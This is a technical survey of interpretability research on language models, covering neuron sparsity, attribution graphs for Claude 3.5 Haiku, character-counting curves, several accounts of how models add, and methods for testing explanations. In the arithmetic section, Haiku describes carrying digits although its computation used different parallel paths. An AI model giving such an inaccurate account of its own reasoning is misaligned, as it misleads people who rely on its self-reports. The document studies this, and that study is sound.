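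### Independent tests and objections

Other groups have also found neurons to be more useful than expected. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's computation as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to the residual stream. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so one that represented both cats and cars should add something about cars whenever it detects a cat. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Some neurons that look polysemantic from their inputs have a simple output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the token "John" both in prompts about the password cracker John the Ripper and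 in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested whether the sparsity result holds across 23 open models. For each model, they measured how many neurons it needs on each token to keep the increase in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation of a single prediction could therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if every neuron is readable.

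They also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left the neurons in the shared expert, which processes every token, untouched. With those neurons included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, or tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

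Superposition may also occur in some parts of a transformer and not others. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, which has to carry many features in limited space, but not in MLP neurons, where interference would cause too much noise. One piece of evidence is that the 2026 parameter decomposition found fewer active pieces in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If Linsefors is right, a model can have both readable neurons and overlapping features, and anyone tracing a signal between layers would still have to deal with interference.

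The new results come from open models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques would work on those companies' unpublished designs.

In the experience of Transluce, the research lab behind the work by Arora and colleagues, readable neurons also aren't enough to explain a complicated behaviour. GPT-2 small's greater-than circuit is a simple example, because no single neuron compares the years. Facts can also be spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts.

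## Tracing features through large language models in use

In March 2025, Anthropic published a method for working out which learned features affect which others as a model answers a prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) described the method. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, on tasks ranging from two-digit addition to medical diagnosis.

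### A stand-in for the MLP layers

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in a model, so it doesn't describe how the model computes one set of activations from another. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers can then replace the MLP layer with the transcoder and calculate directly how much each feature contributes to later ones.

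Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(l) is the residual stream at layer l, then

features at layer l: f(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))
predicted MLP output at layer l = Σ_{k ≤ l} W_dec(k→l) f(k)

JumpReLU sets a number to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the prediction error summed over all layers, plus a penalty that keeps most features inactive.

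Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many layers, give shorter explanations because models often strengthen the same concept layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a seven-step path consisting entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Replacing all of a model's MLP layers with a transcoder gives only a rough copy of the model. In an 18-layer research model, the copy's top choice for the next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts where the original gave its top choice a very high probability.

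To make the copy match the original model exactly on one prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the predicted MLP output differs from the real one, and freeze the attention fractions and the scaling in layer normalisation at their values from the original run. These adjustments guarantee that the copy gives the same output, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

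### Drawing, pruning and testing a graph

With attention frozen, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts. An attribution graph records these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features at each position, the input tokens, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. The edges are

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (connection weight from s to t)

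If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, it adds 1.5 to that feature's input.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers ignore the signs of the edge weights and scale the weights entering each node into shares that sum to one. A path's strength is the product of its shares, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to "say Austin", which supplies half the input to the answer, that path adds 0.2 to the influence of "Texas". The researchers keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence, which typically removes nine tenths of the nodes.

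Hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers group those with similar roles by hand. In a prompt about an invented organisation's acronym, for example, they combined three features for the word "Digital" because only its initial D mattered there. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

The graph describes the copy, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers change a group of features in the original model, usually by setting them to a negative multiple of their normal activation, and check whether later features and the answer change as predicted. With attention frozen, one feature's direct effect on another follows from the same weights that produced the graph, so this part of the test can hardly fail. Effects several steps later are more informative, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes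 in the model's answer.

### From Dallas to Austin in two steps

Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". The graph shows that it does more than recall a similar sentence it had memorised. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to promote "Austin". There are also direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

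Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" produced answers that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues then tested the middle step by replacing "Texas" with "California". They found the "California" features using the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and activated them in the original prompt while suppressing the "Texas" features. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt still mentioned only Dallas. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer. Some replacements with places that aren't US states needed stronger activations.

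### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Haiku writes one token at a time, so it could have left the rhyme until the last word, as Lindsey and colleagues had expected.

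When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit" instead. They also activated a "green" feature from another poem at different positions, but this changed the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, activating "rabbit" or "green" at the line break made the line end with the chosen word 70% of the time. The earlier words changed to suit the new ending. In the original couplet, the "rabbit" features also promoted "like", through features active before comparisons.

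This is planning in a limited but testable sense, because the model represents a possible later word and that representation affects the words leading up to it. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed them in the others, or the model may not always plan.

### How a familiar name leads to a false answer

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it has no record of him. Its "can't answer" features are active by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". The known-answer features don't activate for Batkin, and activating them artificially made the model name an apparently random sport.

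The same mechanism helps explain a false citation. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous image-recognition paper that he didn't write. Several of the features for known names and answers were weakly active, which held back the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the known-name and known-answer features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions worked only at strengths well above the features' normal activations. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that they found only part of the mechanism.

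### Where the tracing stops

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. They estimate that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Error terms account for some of the gap. They have no incoming edges, so influence can't be traced back past them. In an example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer came from the input tokens and the rest from error terms. With separate transcoders for each layer, only 37% came from the tokens. The transcoder for Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the smaller model. On a request for malware written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

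The graphs also don't show why attention heads attend where they do. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the matching step that makes an induction head attend there. Similarly, when Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question, the graph traces the answer to features on the correct option but doesn't show how the model identified that option as correct.

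Each graph covers a single prompt, and generalising from it is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Connection weights between features don't depend on the prompt, but interference makes many of the large weights misleading.

Finally, the copy can use different steps from the original. When the researchers made the same change in both, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), and the differences grew considerably over further layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones unless interventions in the original model confirm them.

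### Counting characters along a curve

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Haiku decides where to break a line in text with a fixed maximum width, as in many emails and court rulings. The researchers started with an attribution graph and ended with a different kind of explanation. To do the task, the model has to count the characters on the current line, work out the width from earlier lines and judge whether the next word fits. Although tokens aren't labelled with their lengths, Haiku was placing line breaks correctly by the third line when the researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

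The graph contained features for position in the line, such as one active between roughly 35 and 55 characters. The researchers found ten such features with overlapping ranges, which suggested that the features represented parts of a continuous quantity. They averaged the residual stream after an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variation among the 150 averages, which lay in order along a smooth, twisting curve. On this account, the model represents the character count as a position on the curve, and the ten features are approximate markers along it.

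Interventions supported this. Removing the six directions worsened predictions much more when the next token was a line break than when it was anything else. In one prompt, replacing the average for the true count, 42, with the average for other counts changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line.

A curve is useful because an attention head compares vectors by their dot product. If count and width were single numbers, the dot product would multiply them. A count of 45 would score 2,250 with a width of 50 and 4,500 with a width of 100, so the line with more room left would score higher. Suppose instead that both lie on a circle, at 2 degrees per character, and the head turns the count forward by 10 degrees. A count of 45 then lines up with a width of 50, for a score of 1, while a width of 100 scores −0.17. The head can therefore detect when five characters remain. A plain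 circle isn't very precise, since 15 remaining characters would still score 0.94. The real curve has extra bends that keep nearby counts further apart.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that compare the character count with the line width. In the residual stream, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. One head's query and key matrices raise this to almost 1 for widths slightly larger than the count, so the head attends to the previous line break as the end of the line approaches. That head alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads use different offsets, and the combined outputs of all these heads distinguish the two cases.

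Late in the model, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a random position with a line break above a random position without one 91% of the time.

The count comes mostly from attention heads in the first two layers, none of which produces the whole curve alone. Each of the main heads attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output is in effect an estimate of the number of tokens on the line, multiplied by about four characters per token and corrected for long or short tokens.

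The researchers used this account to find a way to mislead the model. Some counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, drew attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tested had a moderate effect. The few that caused serious disruption were mostly related to code, and pairs that drew more attention away from the line break tended to disrupt the prediction more.

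The features and the curve describe the same computation, but the curve has far fewer parts. The researchers still needed the features to find the curve. Their first attempt, using only probes and patching, failed because they didn't know which quantities to look for. The approach also requires a known variable, such as a count, by which to arrange the activations, and many concepts have no such variable. The researchers didn't work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one width or how it handles words made of several tokens.

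### Replications and extensions on open models

Outside researchers can't inspect Haiku's weights, so independent checks have to use other models. Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing* announced a free library, built with Decode Research, for drawing attribution graphs of open-weight models. Training the transcoders takes the most computing time, which Ameisen and colleagues estimate at about 210 hours on one H100 processor for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, whose transcoders would have more features.

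Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, hosts joint replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. By August 2025, its users could also draw graphs for Qwen3 4B and run interventions (Lin, 2025, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*).

Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied the method to GPT-2's greater-than task, for which researchers already had a circuit to compare with. The transcoders found meaningful structure with little guidance, but there were hints that they divide the computation differently from the earlier circuit.

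Other extensions deal with attention. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method in its Transformer Circuits Thread that explains attention patterns in terms of pairs of interacting features and adds them to the graphs. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS that does this for open models and replaces attention layers with sparse, more readable parts.

Researchers can also look for intermediate concepts without drawing a graph. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a linear map for each layer that turns activations into a list of concepts the model is representing. This lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. A public demonstration uses Qwen3.6-27B. The lens could reveal a step such as "Texas", but not which features produced it.

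Two papers follow up on the line-break study. T-Tech's *Chasing the counting manifold in open LLMs* rebuilt the line-break test for open models, with public code and probes for the character count at each layer. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* reports that a small Transformer trained on line breaks at one fixed width also forms a counting curve, at about the time its predictions become accurate.

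*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* tested whether similar curves appear for bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers, in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B. Clean curves appeared when the model could read the quantity from individual tokens. Quantities that required combining positions or interpreting meaning had more complicated or incoherent patterns. This difference doesn't fully explain the results, because counting characters also requires combining many positions and Haiku has a clean curve for it. For indentation, the twisting by attention heads was 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen than in the Gemma models.

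## How language models add: one task under several methods

Several research groups have studied how language models add two whole numbers, using different methods on some of the same models. One group found a collection of rules of thumb, another found a trigonometric algorithm, and a third found two calculations running in parallel. Comparing their findings helps show how much a description of a mechanism depends on the method used to find it.

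### Neurons as rules of thumb

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =". Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation to the last position, where MLP layers compute the answer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for each operation.

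Most of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to features such as an even first number. Each neuron whose rule fits the prompt adds a little to the logit of 158, and together they make it the top answer. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics". They listed types of rules by looking at the neurons, and a program matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type.

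Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on prompts that fit the rule by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other prompts. The researchers also used the rules to look for the cause of wrong answers. Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. The model had enough rules for these prompts, but the rules were too weak or failed to apply when they should have.

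In Pythia-6.9B, the final set of rules built up gradually during training, and Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of an earlier, different mechanism. But the first checkpoint they examined was already good at arithmetic, so the study doesn't show whether the ability itself appeared suddenly.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The residual stream at a number a was close to a fixed matrix times this list of nine terms:

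a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair of terms places the number a on a circle, where its position repeats every T numbers. The period-10 circle encodes the last digit, and the period-2 circle encodes whether the number is odd or even. Because the first term grows steadily with a, the points form a generalised helix, a coil that winds at four speeds at once.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers changed the first number in a sum, then replaced that number's activation with the helix's approximation of the original number's activation. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation and 3.09 for a polynomial fit with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

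The researchers proposed that the models add numbers by adding angles, as tiny networks do with the "clock" algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later MLP layers turn it into logits. The researchers also fitted waves to the inputs of the most important 1% of neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with those neurons alone.

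Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that adds the angles, though they suspected that the MLP layers do it using trigonometric identities. The evidence was also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because it has a different kind of MLP layer.

### A rough size and an exact last digit

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes two parallel paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and the other works out its last digit. In the attribution graph, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to "the sum is near 92". Features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to "the sum ends in 5". The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two partial results together determine the answer.

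The last-digit path includes something like a memorised addition table, which the model also uses outside arithmetic. The feature for 6 + 9 was active when Haiku filled in the year of a citation from volume 36 of a journal. Replacing it with the feature for 9 + 9 changed the year from 1995 to 1998.

When asked how it had found 95, Haiku said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same two paths as before, with no carrying. Its description of adding 6 and 9 partly fits the last-digit path, but the rest of its explanation is the method taught in schools. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's written explanations, but learned to do arithmetic separately, without such guidance.

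### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) examines a case where a model's representation suggests the wrong algorithm. Earlier research had found that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months on a circle, in calendar order. But to find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle.

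The researchers asked similar questions about weekdays and hours. When the step was no longer than one full cycle, the model answered 82% of questions correctly for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. With steps of up to two cycles, accuracy fell to 65%, 71% and 71%. The model was always right about months when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when it was higher. If the model added by moving around a circle, going from December to January would be no harder than any other step, so these errors suggest that it uses a different method.

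To locate the calculation, Feucht and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained interventions to find up to 16 directions in the residual stream that hold one variable, such as the starting month. They tested these directions by copying only that part of an activation from one prompt to another. For example, copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December.

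Researchers could swap the starting point and the step separately at the last position, just before the MLP in layer 18, succeeding 93% to 99% of the time across all three calendar tasks. Just after that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly failed, while swapping the answer worked 85% of the time for months and more often for the other two tasks. The MLP therefore seems to combine the two inputs. In plain addition, researchers could first swap the answer at the same layer, although the two inputs were harder to separate before that point.

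Patching between tasks gave more direct evidence of a shared calculation. If the tasks share a calculation, copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into a months question should make the model answer "February". These patches worked about as often as the model correctly answers comparable months questions without patching. They also worked for weekdays and hours, with at least 40% accuracy.

In the other direction, patching from a months question into an addition prompt produced the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month. The model gave different numbers for questions that share an answer, such as 3 and 15 for March, so it had not yet reduced the sum to a month's position in the year.

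The model often computed the right sum even when it answered a months question incorrectly. On such questions, patching revealed the right sum in 63% of interventions (for example, 30 for twenty months after October). In those cases, the mistake must have come later, when the model converted the sum to a month. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue more generally that a model can use a sound procedure and still answer poorly because competing mechanisms outweigh it.

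### The circle the calculation doesn't use

The model does represent the months as a circle, but finding that circle doesn't reveal how the model adds. Probes detected it at the word for the starting month in every layer tested. At the last position, where the model does the addition, they couldn't reliably detect a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the sum had appeared at layer 18. Finding a structure in a network's activations therefore only suggests how the network might compute its answer, even when that structure would suit the task perfectly.

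The probes covered only the five directions along which activations vary most, so they could have missed a circle in the other directions. But the errors after December and the separate sums for the same month are also evidence against a calculation on the circle of months. The circle may still help with another step, such as turning 14 into February, which Feucht and colleagues didn't try to explain.

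### Adding 6 and 8 on several circles

The addition does use circles, but with periods that suit decimal numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain addition and found Fourier features, which represent a number as a position on a circle, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes found circular patterns in the calendar tasks. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the mechanism as several small additions in parallel, each of which keeps only the remainder after division by the period:

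| Period | Remainder of 6 | Remainder of 8 | Remainder of the sum | Sums up to 36 that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | every even number |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24, 29, 34 |
| 10 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 4, 14, 24, 34 |

The highest sum in the months task is 36, for twenty-four months after December. If the sum is 14, periods 2, 5 and 10 together determine only its last digit, which leaves 4, 14, 24 and 34 as candidates. These stand for April, February, December and October. Period 20 narrows the candidates to 14 and 34, and period 50 leaves only 14.

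The period-50 circle could in principle do this alone, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 7.2 degrees apart. The smaller circles probably help to tell neighbours apart, as the extra frequencies do in tiny networks, though Goodfire calls the question somewhat open.

All six periods divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. This fits the finding that patching sometimes produced the sum plus 100. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds when it works with months.

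They tested the circles by steering, which here means moving an activation to the positions for a different sum. In "four months after March", for example, changing the sum from 7 to 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over many prompts, the answers shifted to the chosen targets in all four tasks, even though the probes had been trained only on addition. But the researchers had to make the circles ten times their normal size, and steering still largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". The features affect the answer, but at their normal strength they may not be enough to determine it. Goodfire describes this part of the story as "compelling, but incomplete".

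Weekdays were also harder to explain. When the researchers patched from weekdays into addition, the sums came out 4 higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. But steering worked best with Saturday as 0. The researchers don't know how the model numbers the days.

### Twenty-eight neurons at layer 18

Feucht and colleagues then identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons, that write to the subspace holding the sum. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, and on months within one cycle from 81% to 37%. When they instead set all the layer's other neurons to zero, accuracy was 86% on addition and 78% on months. Most of the remaining loss on addition came from sums of two large numbers, so the researchers probably missed some neurons with long periods.

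The neurons fall into six groups, one per period. Each neuron's activity rises and falls with its group's period and adds to the residual stream along the circle for that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow pointing roughly at 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Two neurons handle odd and even numbers. In problems about months, removing just those two shifted probability from the correct month to its neighbours.

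These neurons also suggest how the model might do the part missing from the helix account. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers computes two values from the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the results. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the step. The trigonometric identities for adding angles require products of this kind, but the researchers didn't show that the neurons follow these identities. In plain addition, both values depend on both numbers.

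### One mechanism at different levels

Rules of thumb and waves can both accurately describe the same neuron. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 4. If the neuron is active only when the wave is positive, it will respond to sums ending in 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. Nikankin and colleagues could classify it as a rule about the last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could fit a cosine to it. Haiku's two paths are also consistent with waves, with long periods giving the sum's rough size and short ones its last digit.

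*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had already proposed a similar division between rough size and remainders. But it attributes the remainders mainly to attention layers, whereas the studies of GPT-J and the Llama models found that MLP layers do most of the computation. It mainly studied a version of GPT-2 with extra training on arithmetic, so the findings may conflict because the models differ.

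The accounts differ more on whether the parts form an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules, and regard Fourier features as only part of the mechanism. The 28 neurons look more organised, since those with the same period jointly produce a position on one circle. The sums that came out 100 too high are also evidence for circles, because a rule for answers between 10 and 20 would not promote 114. But the waves in GPT-J recover only part of the neurons' effect, and some of Haiku's features, such as one for sums that begin with 9, can't be described simply as waves. Circles probably organise much of the addition in these models, alongside rules that can't be reduced to circles.

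The agreement may not extend far beyond addition. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it. The helix also explained multiplication and division less well than addition. Feucht and colleagues studied one model on addition and three calendar tasks, and didn't test questions that count backwards, such as four months before July. The open models in these studies also read each number they were tested on as a single token. Gemma-2-9B reads numbers one digit at a time, so it must need further steps to combine the digits.

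## Testing whether a recovered algorithm is the right one

Different explanations of a network can pass the same ablation tests, as happened with the networks that combine card shuffles. To choose between them, researchers need experiments that would turn out differently depending on which explanation is right. If an explanation names the variables a network computes, researchers can use it to predict which activations can be copied from one input to another without affecting the output, and how copying others will change it.

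*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studies a network that moves through mazes containing a piece of cheese. The researchers thought that 11 channels (grids of activations) tracked the cheese's position. To test this, they replaced the activations in these channels with ones from another maze. The network's behaviour hardly changed when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, but it changed significantly when the cheese was somewhere else.

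### Making the same swap in the algorithm and the network

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, sets out a general theory of such tests. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing any of the algorithm's variables has the same effect as making the matching change in the network. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it first computes S, the sum of the first two, then adds the third.

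1. Run the algorithm and the network on 4, 5, 7. Record S, which is 9, and the activations that supposedly hold it.
2. Run both on 1, 2, 3, but replace S and the matching activations with the recorded ones.
3. The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12. Check whether the network does too.

If those activations instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the network would answer 1 + 12 = 13, and the hypothesis would fail. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

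A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often train an alignment map, a reversible function that transforms a layer's activations to give each variable its own coordinates. The standard method, distributed alignment search, allows only linear maps that rotate or reflect the activations. It adjusts the map until swaps produce the algorithm's answers as often as possible.

### Scrubbing away everything that should not matter

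In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that makes many swaps at once, all of which should leave the network's performance unchanged. In one illustration from this AI safety group, the input is three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A of a network checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D checks whether either is. The third number and another part, C, don't matter. The test then works backwards from the output:

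1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7), for which D should be true.
2. Pick a random input for which D is also true, such as (8, 0, 4). Here A is true and B is false.
3. Compute A using a random input whose first number is above 3, and B using one whose second number isn't. Inside A and B, take the numbers that shouldn't matter from other random inputs.
4. Take C from any input, compute D from all these parts, and measure the loss.

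Researchers repeat this many times and average the loss. The score is 100% if the average loss is the same as the normal model's, and 0% if it is as high as when the correct answers are randomly shuffled.

Redwood Research first applied the method to a small Transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check that the text starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones, while a third checks that no bracket closes before it opens. The hypothesis scored 88% when it specified how the first two heads get their information, 84% when it specified this for the third, and 72% when it specified both. The full test could combine pieces of up to 51 inputs in a single run, so small errors had many chances to add up.

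The standard account of induction heads did much worse, recovering only 35% of a two-layer attention-only model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. This rose to 86% after the researchers revised the account to let the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one and to include some other routes for information. Elhage and colleagues had correctly identified a matching-and-copying mechanism, but the standard account leaves out much of what such heads use on ordinary text.

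It isn't clear how good a score of 72% or 86% is. One of the method's authors later commented that they didn't really know what such numbers meant. They suggested judging explanations by what people can do with them, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. Another commenter reported that the account of modular addition held up quite well under scrubbing.

A wrong explanation can also get a high score. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test can't show which one a part detects. The test can overrate an explanation that omits parts that work against the answer, such as the negative heads in the circuit for Mary and John, because scrambling those parts can help performance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* ranks scrubbing as more permissive than full causal abstraction, which also checks swaps that should change the answer. Scrubbing also takes a lot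 of computation. Conmy and colleagues note that it follows every path through the model separately, and the number of paths grows exponentially.

### Networks with a known algorithm

Researchers can test the methods on networks whose algorithm they already know. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a Transformer. The automatic search ACDC exactly recovered the circuits of two compiled programs when it removed parts by setting them to zero. But compiled networks store each variable in its own part of the residual stream, which trained networks usually don't, so methods that succeed on compiled networks may not work on trained ones.

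InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses trained networks instead. During training, the loss penalises a network whenever a swap doesn't have the effect it would have in the chosen algorithm, or when a part outside the intended circuit affects the output. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, but the circuit is still known.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Aaron Mueller and colleagues, 2025) covers four tasks and five models, from an InterpBench network to Llama-3.1 8B. Attribution patching and methods that learn which connections to keep were best at finding circuits. Distributed alignment search was best at finding a particular variable inside a layer, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. That comparison favours alignment search, which is trained on examples of the target variable.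 The benchmark has no known circuits for its ordinary language models, so it scores circuits in those models by faithfulness.

### A shorter proof as evidence of understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure an explanation by how much it helps prove that a network performs well. They trained 151 Transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP layers, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy.

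The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by 1. Even if the input contains 63 once and 62 three times, 63 gets about 53% of the attention.

If a network has 16.8 million possible inputs, running it on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the network's algorithm to check fewer cases, and assumes worst-case behavior for everything the explanation leaves out.

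| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; it runs every input | 2^47 | 99.9% |
| The separation of attending, copying and the direct path | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Also, the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 2^21 | 70.2% |

The 2^25-operation proof takes about four million times less computation than running every input. The proof works because attention averages what it copies, so the output for a mixed input is a blend of the outputs for simpler ones. If the network is right on the relevant inputs with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed input.

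The guarantee also reflects how well the explanation fits. Some proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single pattern that depends on size. These proofs gave higher guarantees for networks whose tables were closer to that pattern.

But small errors can make a proof's guarantee useless. The embedding, query and key matrices are each close to a simple pattern, but assuming that their errors combine in the worst possible way gives a total error far larger than the real one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Deeper networks have more places where this problem can arise.

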